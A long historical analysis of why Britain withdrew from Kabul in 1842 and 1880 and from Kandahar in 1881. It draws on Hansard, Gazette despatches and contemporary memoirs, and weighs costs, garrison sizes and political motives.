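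As the armies approached, Akbar Khan sent most of the prisoners to Bamiyan, in the mountains to the west. There they won over the commander of their guard, Saleh Mohammad, to whom the British had offered 20,000 rupees (£2,000) and a pension of 12,000 rupees (£1,200) a year. They set out for Kabul after hearing of the Afghan defeat at Tezeen, and horsemen sent by Pollock met them on 17 September. Nott had refused to help with the rescue. He said the government had "thrown the prisoners overboard", and his orders did not mention them. The money freed them more directly than the battle did, but Saleh Mohammad might well have refused it if no British army had been near.

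Pollock then began reprisals. One of his divisions stormed Istalif, north of Kabul, and burned part of it. The British also destroyed the town of Charikar, where rebels had wiped out a Gurkha regiment the year before. In Kabul, Pollock spared the citadel but destroyed the great covered bazaar because Afghans had displayed the mangled bodies of Macnaghten and Burnes there. He ordered his men to leave the rest of the city alone, but many looted it anyway, ruining Indian merchants and members of the Qizilbash community, which had opposed Akbar Khan.

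Pollock was leading a punitive expedition, whereas an army that intended to govern Kabul would have had good reason to protect the bazaar, since trade was one of the few things there that a government could easily tax. The British had briefly put Shah Shuja's son Fateh Jang back on the throne, but in May he had written that he had money for only another ten or fifteen days. Without British cash and troops he had little chance of surviving, so he gave up the throne to another prince and left with the army on 12 October. The troops partly destroyed Jalalabad on the way out, and Afghans attacked the rear of the column until it had cleared the Khyber Pass.

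### The reasons Ellenborough gave

Ellenborough wrote his proclamation at Simla, in the room where Auckland had written his justification for the war, and dated it 1 October, exactly four years after Auckland's. Khan notes that Ellenborough did not issue it at once and concludes that he chose the date to embarrass Auckland.

By then he knew that Kabul had fallen, but not yet that the prisoners were safe. He told the Secret Committee, in a letter printed in the British government's official journal, The Gazette, that news of their safety had reached him on the night of 4 October. The southern withdrawal was already well under way. According to another letter in The Gazette, the first of Brigadier England's columns had come down through the Bolan Pass on 19 September, and according to his despatch in the Royal Gazette, the last troops left Quetta on 1 October.

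In the proclamation, Ellenborough blamed the war on Auckland's mistakes about both rulers. He described Dost Mohammad as a chief "believed to be hostile" and Shah Shuja as a king "represented to be popular". He complained that the "enormous expenditure" on a large army far from its own frontier had held up every improvement in India.

He also thought that the occupation made India harder to defend. He argued that forcing a king on the Afghans would tempt them to side with the first invader. If the army returned to India, the mountains and rivers would stand between it and any enemy from the west, instead of cutting it off from its supplies, though he doubted that such an enemy existed. On this reasoning, the occupation's yield was negative, because Britain was paying to weaken its own position.

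The proclamation was partly an attack on a political opponent, so it is not a neutral account of motives. But Ellenborough had made much the same argument about cost in 1839, when the war was going well.

### What the war cost, and what Russia had stopped threatening

The total cost of the first war is uncertain, but the annual bill of £1.25 million gives a rough minimum. At that rate, holding Afghanistan from August 1839 until the rising of November 1841 cost about £2.8 million, or nearer £1.4 million if half of the spending was for Upper Sindh, as Macnaghten claimed. Neither figure includes the invasion or the campaigns of 1842, so the whole war must have cost a good deal more.

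Kaye writes that supporting Shah Shuja had drained the Company's finances "to the dregs". Britain was also at war with China until August 1842, which took Indian troops and money. The peace treaty gave Britain a large indemnity, but Ellenborough had ordered the withdrawal months before it was signed. In 1842 he seems to have worried at least as much about soldiers as about money. He thought the main danger was having so many troops outside India, and that weakening Britain's defences at home would be worse than leaving its losses unavenged.

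Meanwhile, the threat the occupation was meant to counter had receded. The Persians had given up the siege of Herat before the British army marched. In November 1839 a Russian force set out for Khiva, a Central Asian state north-west of Afghanistan whose raiders had enslaved Russian subjects. Severe winter weather forced it to turn back in February 1840. A British officer then persuaded Khiva's ruler to free about 400 Russian captives, which removed much of Russia's reason to try again. Britain and Russia were also working together over Turkey and Egypt. Khan doubts that Britain could have left Afghanistan alone after 1842 if relations with Russia had not improved.

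Rawlinson still saw a danger. In May 1842 he warned that a sudden departure from Kandahar would leave Persia dominant there and at Herat, and might bring about what Britain had feared in 1838. He thought strong threats against Russia and Persia would be the best protection.

The timing is also hard to explain by Russia alone. Khan suggests that Britain could have left with honour in late 1840, after Russia's failure at Khiva and Dost Mohammad's surrender, but Auckland kept the troops there for another year. Britain already had less to gain from the occupation by late 1840, so something else must explain why it finally left in 1842.

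### Did the lost army decide it?

The destruction of the Kabul garrison explains much of the timing. In March 1841 Auckland knew what the occupation cost and chose to continue it, but within weeks of hearing about the rising he was planning to withdraw. The disaster discredited Macnaghten's promises that the country was growing quieter and cheaper to hold, and the murder of Shah Shuja in April 1842 left Britain without a plausible client ruler.

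But the shock of defeat also gave the British a reason to return to Kabul. Kaye thought withdrawal was sound policy, but that leaving after a defeat might have shaken British rule in India. If humiliation had been the main reason for leaving, the victories of September should have weakened the case for it. Pollock and Nott had two armies at Kabul, and a prince had asked for their help. Ellenborough still did not reconsider, and Pollock had never asked to stay beyond the autumn. The occupation's cost and low yield explain the decision to leave better than shock does.

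The change of governor also mattered. The Conservatives had taken office in London before the Kabul rising, and they might have ended the occupation even if the garrison had survived. Ellenborough was still willing to hold some territory. In 1843 he defended keeping several positions on the lower Indus, partly to deny that route to the Sikhs or a European power and partly because he felt one withdrawal was enough. He had also agreed to let the Sikhs occupy Jalalabad after the British left, so that they would keep the Afghans busy at no cost to India.

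### Why Dost Mohammad could go home

On 25 October Ellenborough announced that he would free Dost Mohammad, his family and the other Afghan captives once the army had crossed the Indus. In the notification, which the Royal Gazette printed in full, he explained that Akbar Khan had refused a general exchange of prisoners. Now that the British captives were free, he could show mercy. He required the released chiefs to attend his court at Firozpur, on the Indian side of the Sutlej, but did not make their freedom depend on a treaty or a promise to keep Russia out.

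Britain also had practical reasons for mercy. Dost Mohammad was no longer useful as a hostage, and Britain had no rival candidate it was willing to support. Ellenborough had already offered in his proclamation to recognise any government the Afghans accepted, as long as it was able and willing to live peacefully with its neighbours. Dost Mohammad had governed Kabul for more than a decade without British money, so he was probably the cheapest ruler available.

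Dost Mohammad returned as ruler of Kabul only, as others again held Kandahar and Herat. Khan finds that he came back with remarkably little bitterness and with respect for British strength, though Akbar Khan remained hostile until his death. Dost Mohammad sent cavalry to help the Sikhs in their second war with Britain, hoping to recover Peshawar. But in 1855 and 1857 he signed treaties with the British, whose help he had wanted before they invaded Afghanistan.

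## Why could Britain not govern Kabul in 1879–80?

Britain could hold Kabul, but it had no Afghan government to rule through. Frederick Roberts took the city in October 1879 with few losses. Within two months its ruler had abdicated, his chief ministers were prisoners, and the districts around it were in revolt. Roberts defeated the revolt, but the army then needed many more troops to guard against another. By the spring of 1880 the viceroy, Lord Lytton, wanted the troops out by autumn but was still looking for somebody to hand the city to.

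### Martial law

When news of Cavagnari's death reached India in early September, the army was not ready to march. Hensman, the only special correspondent with Roberts's force, complained in *The Afghan War of 1879-80* that the army had let its transport on the frontier dwindle after the peace, perhaps to save money. It had to gather mules, camels and bullocks from Peshawar and the frontier districts before it could move 6,000 men on Kabul.

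Roberts wrote in *Forty-One Years in India* that the Government of India ordered him to take control of the capital, disarm its people, investigate the attack on the embassy and punish the guilty quickly and in public. It expected that he would probably have to exercise "supreme authority in Kabul". Roberts had no political experience, and he admitted that the political work worried him more than the fighting.

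Yakub Khan had come into the British camp before the army reached Kabul. On the morning of 12 October he walked into Roberts's tent and resigned, saying he would rather cut grass for the British than rule Afghanistan. Roberts asked him to keep his title until Lytton replied. At noon Roberts went to the Bala Hissar, the citadel, and read out a proclamation accusing the people of Kabul of rebelling against Yakub Khan.

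Roberts announced that he would spare the city but fine it, pull down buildings near the citadel and impose martial law for ten miles around. Anyone who carried a weapon in the streets risked death. He offered a reward of 50 rupees (£5) for each person who had been involved in the embassy attack or had fought the British since 3 September. He then arrested four of Yakub Khan's chief advisers, including the Mustaufi, a senior finance official, and made a British general governor of the city.

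The British executed about 100 Afghans. Forbes, in the chapter *The Lull Before the Storm*, wrote that many of them died for treason against Yakub Khan. He called this "strange law and stranger justice", since Yakub Khan had himself gone over to the enemy. Roberts defended himself in a letter, printed in Hansard, that the Secretary of State for India read to the Lords in February 1880. He denied hanging anyone simply for fighting and said he had offered rewards to catch people involved in the massacre. But his own proclamation offered a separate reward for people who had only fought.

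Roberts had withdrawn that reward in November and declared an amnesty. By then he had concluded that Yakub Khan knew of a planned demonstration against the embassy and let it happen, so he could hardly keep treating men as rebels for doing what their ruler had secretly wanted.

In the same letter, Roberts wrote that he disliked martial law and would be glad to end it "as soon as some other form of government can be decided upon", but months after he had taken the city, nobody had decided on one.

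### Why the Afghans stopped waiting

Roberts explained the revolt in a despatch of 23 January 1880, published in The London Gazette. He had advanced too fast for the Afghans to organise against him. After his victory at Charasiab, they probably expected the British to punish them heavily and then withdraw, as in 1842, so most people waited.

But the British army stayed, settling into Sherpur, a walled camp that Sher Ali had built outside the city for his own soldiers. The British seized the Afghan artillery, began to dismantle the Bala Hissar, and sent Yakub Khan to India as a prisoner. Preachers led by an aged cleric known as Mushk-i-Alam denounced the occupation in every city and village. The women of Yakub Khan's family appealed for help and handed out hidden treasure. Many people also hoped to plunder the British camp. Roberts thought that only the chiefs' distrust of one another had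 kept them from uniting, and that by December religious feeling had overcome that distrust.

Roberts's army also needed months of food to stay for the winter. He demanded the grain and forage that nearby districts owed the state in taxes. The headmen of Maidan, on the road to Ghazni, refused to deliver the grain. With Ghilzai help, they attacked the cavalry who came to collect it and killed Roberts's Afghan agent. Roberts destroyed the chief headman's fort and took his grain. He recalled in his memoirs that there was no more trouble after that, but he wrote in his despatch that the people of Maidan, Logar and Wardak were in touch with those of Kohistan about a joint attack on Kabul, both before and after this expedition.

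Roberts also contradicted himself about the causes. In the letter read to the Lords, he claimed that the preachers had called for a holy war "quite irrespective of any action taken by us", but his despatch listed British provocations. The despatch is more believable, because he had good reason to leave that list out.

### The siege of Sherpur

Roberts tried to break up the revolt before its forces could join. According to his despatch in The Gazette, he sent one column west towards Maidan on 8 December and another round by the south the next day to cut off the enemy's retreat. On the 11th a force of cavalry and horse artillery, with no infantry, ran into about 10,000 Afghans and had to abandon its guns temporarily. Frederick Haines, the commander-in-chief in India, praised Roberts for extricating himself, but wrote in a letter in The Gazette that "defective information" about the size of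 the revolt had left the troops scattered and in serious danger. After two months in Kabul, the British still knew little about what people 25 miles away were planning.

On the 13th the troops stormed the Takht-i-Shah, a steep peak south of the city. Almost at once Roberts learned that the city's inhabitants had joined the tribesmen. The next day his men took the Asmai heights, but the Afghans drove them off a nearby hill and captured two guns. A signalling officer reported that the crowds in the valley reminded him of Epsom on Derby day. Roberts decided that he could not hold his ground and withdrew everyone into Sherpur. That night the Afghans occupied the city and the Bala Hissar.

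Roberts had about 7,000 effective men to defend a perimeter of four and a half miles. He knew what had gone wrong for Elphinstone in 1841, and this time the food was inside the walls, with nearly four months' supply for the men. He also held the whole ridge that protected the camp. But he suspected that some of the Afghan nobles sheltering with him were writing to the enemy, and he worried about his Pashtun soldiers, whom the besiegers kept urging to change sides. Charles Gough, who was bringing reinforcements from the Khyber side, stopped at Jagdalak because he thought his force too weak to go on. Roberts ordered him to advance anyway, with 1,381 men.

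Mohammad Jan, the Afghan commander, had proclaimed Yakub Khan's young son Musa Khan as Amir. At dawn on 23 December a beacon on the Asmai heights signalled the assault. The Afghans attacked the walls with scaling ladders and several times reached the obstacles in front of the walls, but the defenders drove them back with breech-loading rifles. Late in the morning Roberts sent out four guns and a cavalry regiment to attack the Afghans' flank. The assault was over by one o'clock, and by the next morning the besiegers had gone. Roberts suggested in The Gazette that news of Gough's approach had hurried their departure.

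Roberts accepted an estimate that he faced more than 100,000 Afghans, while FIBIS's *Siege of Sherpur Cantonment* gives 50,000. He put Afghan losses at 3,000 or more and his own at 18 killed from 15 to 23 December. But a full casualty return in The Gazette lists 103 killed and 263 wounded on his side from 10 December onwards. Most of the British and Indian deaths therefore occurred outside the walls, in the few days when Roberts was trying to control the country around Kabul.

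### What it took to be safe

Kabul quickly became calm. Roberts declared a second amnesty, which excluded four named leaders and the murderers of an Afghan noble. Nearly 200 of the leading men who had fought him soon came to a meeting. By the end of December the bazaars were as crowded as ever. The Qizilbash and many merchants had stayed out of the revolt and passed Roberts information during the siege.

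Roberts no longer relied on goodwill. *Forty-One Years in India* says his engineers levelled every walled enclosure within 1,000 yards of the camp, built forts on the surrounding heights and put two bridges strong enough for artillery across the river. In the autumn he had left nearby villages standing to avoid antagonising the inhabitants, and the besiegers had used them for cover. Haines thought he had been right to leave them standing. Much of what made the garrison safer also gave people near Kabul a new reason to hate it.

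The government was planning a wider campaign to pacify the country before leaving it. Roberts asked for eight more infantry regiments, a cavalry brigade and three artillery batteries for this campaign, and enough recruits to bring his existing regiments up to strength. The government agreed. By the end of April he had nearly 14,000 men at Kabul, with 12,500 camp followers to feed. Another 15,000 soldiers held the road through the Khyber Pass. In May Donald Stewart arrived from Kandahar with a further division.

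| Date | Troops at or near Kabul | Troops on the Khyber road |
|---|---|---|
| September 1879 | 6,000 planned for the march | – |
| November 1879 | about 8,000 | about 11,000 |
| December 1879 | 7,000 effective in Sherpur, then about 1,400 with Gough | – |
| End of April 1880 | nearly 14,000 | 15,000 |
| May 1880 | about 21,000, with Stewart's division | about 15,000 |

The fighting continued in the spring. Stewart had to win a battle at Ahmed Khel on his way north. On 25 April men from Logar surrounded a British detachment at Charasiab. Reinforcements scattered them, killing more than 200 and losing four. The British kept winning and lost very few men, but in six months the force in and around Kabul had grown by more than half, and the government had still not found anyone to take over from that force.

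### What to do with Afghanistan

Roberts wrote that at the start of 1880 the authorities in India and London were asking "What was to be done with Afghanistan now we had got it?" and who could rule there with any chance of surviving.

Roberts wanted to break the country up. He pointed out that after returning to Kabul, Dost Mohammad had needed 14 years to win Kandahar and 21 to take Herat. Sher Ali had needed five years and British help to master the country, and had then turned against Britain. Roberts expected any king Britain made strong to do the same sooner or later. He thought that even a loyal king's death would lead to another war over the succession. The Government of India adopted Roberts's policy on 7 January and began looking for a ruler for Kabul alone.

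That made the task smaller but no easier. A ruler who depended on Britain would need British troops to protect him, as Shah Shuja had, while one who could manage without them could defy Britain or demand more than Kabul.

Lytton was in a hurry, and according to Roberts he wanted to end the occupation of northern Afghanistan before Parliament met. Lord Beaconsfield's Conservative government had appointed him, and its opponents were attacking its Afghan policy. Rumours of a general election reached India in January. Lepel Griffin, the official Lytton chose to handle the negotiations, reached Kabul on 20 March, according to Forbes's chapter *The Ameer Abdurrahman*. Before Griffin set out, Lytton told him that the army must be able to leave by early autumn at the latest. Lytton also telegraphed Lord Cranbrook, the Secretary of State, that he needed an Afghan authority to take over the north "not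 later than next autumn, and if possible earlier".

The Liberals won the election in April, and news of their new government reached Kabul on 5 May, so they inherited a Conservative plan to leave the north. But they had probably influenced that plan from opposition, since the coming election was one reason for Lytton's haste. Forbes gives the strain of the occupation as another reason, and writes that the government had definitely decided to leave before a second winter.

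Britain was prepared to leave Kabul to a ruler it had not chosen. Roberts had suggested that if no strong candidate appeared, the British should let the Afghans choose anyone except Yakub Khan and then go. Alfred Lyall, the Government of India's Foreign Secretary, told him they would have to do this unless they could make contact with Abdur Rahman.

### Bargaining with Abdur Rahman

In January, 70 of the chiefs who had besieged Sherpur wrote from Ghazni to demand Yakub Khan's return. Roberts refused and sent the Mustaufi, whom he had released under the December amnesty, to ask them for another candidate.

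Soon afterwards, Roberts heard that Abdur Rahman was in northern Afghanistan. Abdur Rahman's mother, who lived in Kandahar, then told Stewart about a letter her son had written to Ayub Khan. Ayub Khan had invited him to join a march against the British, and Abdur Rahman had replied that he would have nothing to do with Sher Ali's family and was too weak to fight the British. He was living on a Russian pension and needed Russia's permission to leave its territory. But if the British invited him, he would treat the invitation as an order.

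Lytton arranged for Abdur Rahman's mother to tell him that he could have Kabul and Afghan Turkestan, the province north of the Hindu Kush, if he accepted quickly. Cranbrook asked where Abdur Rahman was, and preferred that Afghan nobles make the offer, with as little sign of British influence as possible.

By the end of March, Abdur Rahman had taken Afghan Turkestan. On 1 April Griffin wrote to ask what he wanted. Abdur Rahman sent a friendly but guarded reply, hoping for recognition as Amir under the protection of both Russia and Britain. He also asked a messenger to find out Britain's conditions for friendship. Griffin had to answer that the Government of India would not discuss Russia's place in Afghanistan with him, because Britain had always insisted on keeping foreign influence out.

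On 13 April a deputation from the Ghazni chiefs came to Kabul with a petition for Yakub Khan's return. Mohammad Jan, 12 other nobles and 189 influential tribesmen had signed it. Griffin refused again, and told the assembled chiefs that Britain did not intend to annex Afghanistan. He said the army would leave once the country was peaceful and had a friendly Amir, but Kandahar would remain separate.

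The British intercepted most of Abdur Rahman's letters to his supporters. The letters showed that he was building up his strength and resented the loss of Kandahar. He told Griffin that he expected all the territory his grandfather Dost Mohammad had ruled. On 3 July The Spectator reported that his friendly reply to the British offer had avoided the question of Kandahar and caused great distrust at Simla. Some officials talked of restoring Yakub Khan or installing Ayub Khan. Roberts argued that the British had gone too far with Abdur Rahman to drop him merely because he was "not running quite straight".

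By then the Mustaufi had taken up Ayub Khan's cause, and the British deported him for urging the chiefs to oppose them. Roberts thought the Mustaufi deserved it but regretted that it broke up the only party that could have balanced Abdur Rahman. Roberts believed Abdur Rahman could see that he might get better terms as the British position weakened.

The new ministers in London continued the talks. On 5 July the Liberal Secretary of State, Lord Hartington, told the Commons that Stewart could conduct them if Griffin had to leave Kabul, according to Hansard. That month Griffin reported that Abdur Rahman now understood he would have to accept British terms. A few days later Abdur Rahman arrived in Kohistan, just north of Kabul.

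On 22 July Stewart held a public ceremony at which the British recognised Abdur Rahman as Amir of Kabul. The army's orders to leave went out immediately afterwards. The British agreed to give him guns and up to ten lakhs (£100,000) to start with, but no regular subsidy. According to *A collection of treaties, engagements and sanads*, an official compilation, he "readily accepted" Kabul without Kandahar, but his letters suggest that he was much less willing. There was no formal treaty, but British officials explained their intentions to him at a conference at Zimma on 31 July and 1 August.

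Abdur Rahman was a client ruler, since he took British money and guns. But unlike Shah Shuja, he had won a province before Britain recognised him, and the government told him he would have to hold Kabul with his own resources.

### Did the Afghans mean to raise the cost?

The leaders of the December rising seem to have wanted a quick victory. Roberts reported that they planned to seize the city, surround the camp and destroy the garrison as it retreated through the passes, and that they reminded their followers that this had worked in 1842. Roberts was their enemy and relied on informers, but his account fits the attack on 23 December, when the leaders sent men with ladders against breech-loading rifles. They would have had little reason to do that if they had wanted to wear Britain down slowly.

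Smaller attacks increased the number of armed men the occupation needed. In September 1879, Hensman reported, two or three hundred Mangal tribesmen raided a convoy carrying telegraph equipment, killed 27 people and took 84 mules. The raiders may have wanted only the mules, but the British responded by ordering at least 25 armed men to accompany every 100 animals, so every later convoy needed a larger escort.

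Barfield judges that the British left because they saw more benefit in leaving. This explains the British decision without requiring any Afghan to have planned it. The pattern is easier to see afterwards in the garrison returns than in the chiefs' known writings from the time, when their petitions asked for Yakub Khan.

The Mustaufi may have come closest to thinking in these terms. In a footnote to his memoirs, Roberts wrote that the Mustaufi had no great love for the British and was anxious to see them gone. But he was "wise enough to know that no armed opposition could effect his purpose", and believed that only a stable government under a ruler Britain could accept would make them leave. This is Roberts's interpretation, published years later. It is also hard to reconcile with the Mustaufi's deportation for stirring up resistance, unless he had come to think that fighting might persuade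 Britain to accept Ayub Khan.

The Mustaufi underrated the effect of the fighting, if Roberts was right about him. The December rising showed the British how large an army they would need to stay and gave Lytton another reason to look for a ruler quickly, though it did not drive them out. Abdur Rahman, who had told Ayub Khan that resistance was useless, gained more from the rising than the men who had attacked Sherpur.

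Roberts wrote that by July most Afghans had decided they could get rid of the British only by accepting whatever settled government Britain set up. They were also tired of the war. For months they had been feeding bands of volunteer fighters, who were "eating them out of house and home".

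## Why did Britain give up Kandahar in 1881?

Britain gave up Kandahar because the Liberal ministers who took office in the spring of 1880 thought it would be expensive to keep and would add little to India's security. No Afghan army was forcing the British out. When Parliament debated the withdrawal in March 1881, British troops had held the city for six months without serious trouble, so politicians could argue openly about its cost, revenue and purpose. But the government had decided to leave months before it produced the figures it used in the debate.

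### Maiwand and the relief of Kandahar

In early 1880 the British still hoped to hold southern Afghanistan through a client ruler. They had separated Kandahar from Kabul and recognised its local governor, the Wali, as ruler. That summer Ayub Khan marched on Kandahar from Herat, and the Wali's troops deserted. On 27 July, at Maiwand, Ayub Khan defeated a brigade of about 2,500 British and Indian soldiers under George Burrows. More than 960 of them died in the battle or on the 45-mile retreat, during which villagers attacked the survivors. The British commander at Kandahar then forced about 12,000 Afghans out of the city before Ayub Khan besieged it. Roberts's relief force from Kabul routed Ayub Khan's army on 1 September and captured its guns.

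Roberts's victory saved the city but not the plan for a client ruler. Lord Ripon, the Liberal viceroy who had replaced Lytton, saw that the Wali would survive only if British troops protected him. Britain now had to garrison the province, hand it to another Afghan ruler, or leave. Although Britain had won the last battle, Maiwand had therefore made staying more expensive.

On 11 November 1880 Lord Hartington, the Secretary of State for India, wrote to Ripon that ministers would disapprove of any permanent occupation. He wanted the troops out at the earliest suitable date. The Conservatives challenged this policy in both Houses the following March, led by Lytton in the Lords and Edward Stanhope, a former India minister, in the Commons.

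### Laing's sum

Samuel Laing, a Liberal MP with experience of Indian affairs, complained on 25 March that the House had heard very little about cost. In his speech, printed in Hansard, he compared the cost of holding Kandahar with the revenue it would yield.

Laing began with the cost of the garrison. Britain had practically no friends around Kandahar, unlike around Quetta, its outpost nearer India, so the army would have to occupy the whole province, with smaller garrisons outside the city. Laing thought this would take at least 20,000 men. General Henry Norman, who opposed staying, had given the same number, and Evelyn Baring, the new finance member of the viceroy's council, had estimated a little over 21,000. At £100 a year for each man, Laing's garrison would cost £2 million a year, £1 million more than the same troops would cost in India. The province's entire revenue was £200,000.

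The yearly loss from holding Kandahar depended on whether India needed new soldiers. If it had to recruit 20,000 extra men, it would spend £2 million and get back £200,000, a loss of £1.8 million. If it moved men it was already paying, the extra cost would be £1 million and the loss £800,000.

Those who wanted to stay assumed that India could move existing troops. Lord George Hamilton, a Conservative, pointed out that India had employed 55,000 men in Afghanistan during the war without noticeably enlarging its army. Laing answered that soldiers stationed at Kandahar would be no use in an emergency in India and would probably need help themselves. He added that if India could spare 20,000 men, it should disband them and save the money. By that reasoning, the full £1.8 million counts as a cost even for troops already on the payroll, but only if India would otherwise have disbanded them.

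Arthur Balfour, a Conservative and future prime minister, replied that railways had made it easier to bring troops from Kandahar to Delhi than it had been to bring them from the Punjab during the uprising of 1857. But the railway did not yet reach Kandahar. Denzil Onslow, who wanted to keep the city permanently, said he would not do so without a railway.

Laing's calculation probably understated the loss. He left out barracks, forts, roads and hospitals, and he expected that a threat from Russia, Persia or Kabul would nearly double the number of troops needed. He also counted all the revenue towards the army's costs, although he did not think it would cover even the civil administration. James Bryce, another Liberal, told the House that the district would pay no more than a fifth of its civil costs. If Laing's revenue figure was right, civil government would cost at least £1 million a year,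 raising the two possible losses to at least £1.8 million and £2.8 million. Bryce relied on unnamed people who knew the district, so his fraction deserves less weight than the number of troops.

### An estimate from an opponent of staying

According to Hansard, Hartington told the Commons that the government estimated it would cost roughly £1.4 million a year to hold the city and the road back to the old frontier with a smaller force than the one already there. The existing force would cost a little over £950,000 at ordinary peacetime rates in India, but Hartington expected extra charges beyond the frontier to bring that to almost £2 million. Nobody had estimated the cost of holding the whole province, because nobody knew how many troops it would need.

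William Palliser, a Conservative MP, asked whether the estimate came from people who wanted to leave Kandahar. In his answer on 18 February, recorded in Hansard, Hartington admitted that an officer opposed to keeping the city had prepared it. He also admitted that other senior authorities had given much lower figures, but said he knew of no detailed calculations behind those figures.

The clearest lower figure was Roberts's estimate of the garrison. He wanted to keep Kandahar and thought 13,500 men would be enough. Hamilton added that only the Indian soldiers would need double allowances. But at Laing's £100 a head, Roberts's force would have cost £1.35 million, almost the same as the official estimate. The officer's opinions therefore do not seem to have inflated his total much, unless £100 a head was too high.

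| Garrison | Yearly cost | Loss if the troops are additional | Loss if they come from India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 men (Laing) | £2,000,000 | £1,800,000 | £800,000 |
| Official estimate | £1,400,000 | £1,200,000 | £500,000 |
| 13,500 men (Roberts), at Laing's rate | £1,350,000 | £1,150,000 | £475,000 |

All the losses in the table already subtract £200,000 in revenue, and the last column assumes that service at Kandahar doubled a soldier's cost. Even on Roberts's numbers, Kandahar would have lost money every year. Whether the garrison came from existing troops or new recruits affected the loss more than the garrison's size did.

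Some of those who wanted to stay expected even higher costs. Henry Fawcett, now Postmaster General, told the Commons that Frederick Haines, the former commander-in-chief in India, thought Kandahar needed a larger garrison than Norman did. Haines also expected the cost to exceed the revenue by a wide margin for many years. Lord Napier of Magdala, an earlier commander-in-chief, believed that Indian soldiers would need special pay to serve so far from home, and that Britain should bear at least half the cost. Both men supported holding the city and so had reason to keep their estimates low, which makes their views stronger evidence of the high cost than the official estimate. However, Fawcett, who reported their views, wanted to leave.

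### The £9 million mistake

Ministers had good reason to distrust low estimates. In February 1880 John Strachey, then India's finance member, had estimated that the whole war would cost little more than £10 million. By August 1881 the total, including frontier railways, was £23,412,000, according to The Spectator.

In a reply printed in Hansard, Hartington explained that the Government of India had underestimated the war's cost because it relied on the military spending recorded in its audited accounts instead of the money its treasuries had paid out. In a war, cash could leave the treasuries long before it appeared in those accounts. On 2 March 1880, according to an MP's question to Hartington, the government was still underestimating the cost by £9 million, and in its budget that day it cut taxes and declined to raise a loan. Later that month it noticed that its cash balances would be lower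 than expected. On 8 April the viceroy reported that spending was far above the estimate, and on 4 May his government expressed strong doubts about the army's figures. Hartington later ordered the Government of India to count military money as spent when it left the treasury.

Part of the apparent rise to £23.4 million came from the exchange rate. In March 1881 Lord Enfield gave the Lords a revised estimate of 2,349 lakhs of rupees, according to Hansard. He converted this to £19,574,000, at twelve rupees to the pound. At ten rupees to the pound, it is about £23.5 million. The war therefore probably cost no more in August than officials had expected in March. The comparison with Strachey's £10 million may be misleading for the same reason, if he also used twelve rupees to the pound.

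Britain contributed £5 million to the war, but India still had to find £18.4 million. Hartington calculated that without the war and the railways, India would have had surpluses totalling about £9.5 million over four years, even after setting aside £1.5 million a year for famine relief. India spent those surpluses on the war, along with £4.5 million from its cash balances and £4 million of the famine relief money.

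Fawcett was especially angry about the famine money. To raise £1.5 million for the fund, the Indian government had taxed people earning as little as four shillings a week, and it had promised to spend the money only on famine relief. Fawcett said it broke that promise within a year. Hamilton argued that India could afford Kandahar because he expected a surplus of about £4.3 million that year. He was probably right, but keeping Kandahar would still have left India less to spend on famine relief or tax cuts, and Indian taxpayers had no vote on the decision.

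### What was Kandahar worth?

Conservatives believed that Russia could use its influence in Kabul to cause trouble in India whenever the two empires quarrelled in Europe. Few claimed that Russia was about to invade India. Hamilton said he did not fear an invasion, and Stafford Northcote, who led the party in the Commons, worried mainly about intrigue.

They had some evidence for this. In a speech recorded in Hansard, Stanhope reminded the House that the Russian foreign ministry had denied on 2 July 1878 that it was sending a mission to Kabul, although the envoy had left Samarkand 18 days earlier. Some of his staff stayed in Kabul until December. Russia had also taken control of Khiva after denying that it meant to. Its troops had recently captured Geok Tepe, on the way to Merv, and the Conservatives feared that Herat would be next.

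Lytton wanted to use Kandahar to control western Afghanistan as far as Herat. Hansard records him telling the Lords that Britain could then ignore what happened in Kabul. He said he would never have recommended recognising Abdur Rahman, who had lived on Russian money, if he had expected Britain to give up Kandahar. He also predicted that a railway would bring the trade of Central Asia to Karachi and Calcutta. Bryce replied that Russia already had that trade, and that Afghanistan, a poor country of four million people, had little more to offer.

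In a confidential memorandum of 1878, which the Liberals published, Lytton wrote that occupying Kandahar would not strengthen the frontier. He said he had changed his mind after Cavagnari was murdered and Russian letters were found in Kabul. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that he valued Kandahar mainly as insurance against an unreliable ruler in Kabul.

The Liberals thought holding Kandahar would make such a ruler less reliable. Hartington said Abdur Rahman's main difficulty was a lack of money, yet Britain was occupying what the Conservatives themselves called Afghanistan's richest province. Laing argued that breaking up the country made it easier for Russia to find allies there. The Liberals could also quote Roberts, who had written, "The less the Afghans see of us the less they will dislike us." If they were right, the occupation was reducing the strategic benefit it was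 meant to provide.

Lord Derby, a former Conservative foreign secretary, told the Lords that the Afghans would always hate whichever power was on their soil. According to The Spectator, he concluded that if Russia ever entered Afghanistan, Britain could follow as the Afghans' friend. Lytton, who had spoken before him, thought Britain could easily retake Kandahar within a few months, but perhaps not after two or three years. Northcote expected people who had helped the British to feel betrayed and not help again. Still, British armies had occupied Kandahar with little difficulty near the start of both wars, which suggests leaving did not have to be final.

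The Conservatives also argued that withdrawal would damage British prestige. Balfour described prestige as "an army without recruiting" and warned that without it Britain would need more than the 90,000 men it already had in India. Leaving Kandahar might therefore save money there but cost more elsewhere. Stanhope thought the timing especially bad, soon after Maiwand and while British troops were also doing badly in another part of the world. Northcote expected Indians to conclude that Britain could not afford £1.5 million a year.

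Bryce answered that the fear of being thought afraid was the most dangerous fear, and that the best time to leave was after a victory. Balfour may have been right that prestige kept the garrison small, but nobody could measure how much of it Britain would lose by leaving Kandahar. His argument could justify keeping almost any conquest, however little it was worth.

The pledges to Kandahar's people were harder to dismiss. On 15 March 1880 Stewart had told the city's headmen that there was no chance of a ruler in Kabul taking control of them, but the government was now preparing to hand the city to Abdur Rahman. Hamilton quoted a political officer who expected Ayub Khan to drive Abdur Rahman out and kill everyone who had been friendly to the British.

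Hartington argued that the Wali's mutinous troops, and the villagers who had attacked the retreat from Maiwand, had released Britain from any promise. He did not believe that either ruler would take revenge on traders who had merely served whoever held the city. Anyone in real danger could leave with the army, as some had at Kabul. But the people who had trusted Stewart had not necessarily joined the attacks on the column, and exile was a poor substitute for the protection he had promised them. Hartington admitted that fighting was likely after the British left.

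### Did the election decide it?

William Gladstone, the prime minister, had attacked the Afghan war while campaigning for election in Midlothian, Scotland. Onslow traced the withdrawal to that campaign. Lytton told the Lords that ministers had made pledges to their most ignorant supporters before studying the question. Balfour said he would have been glad to believe that economy and morality explained the policy, but he thought ministers were giving up Kandahar mainly because of their election speeches.

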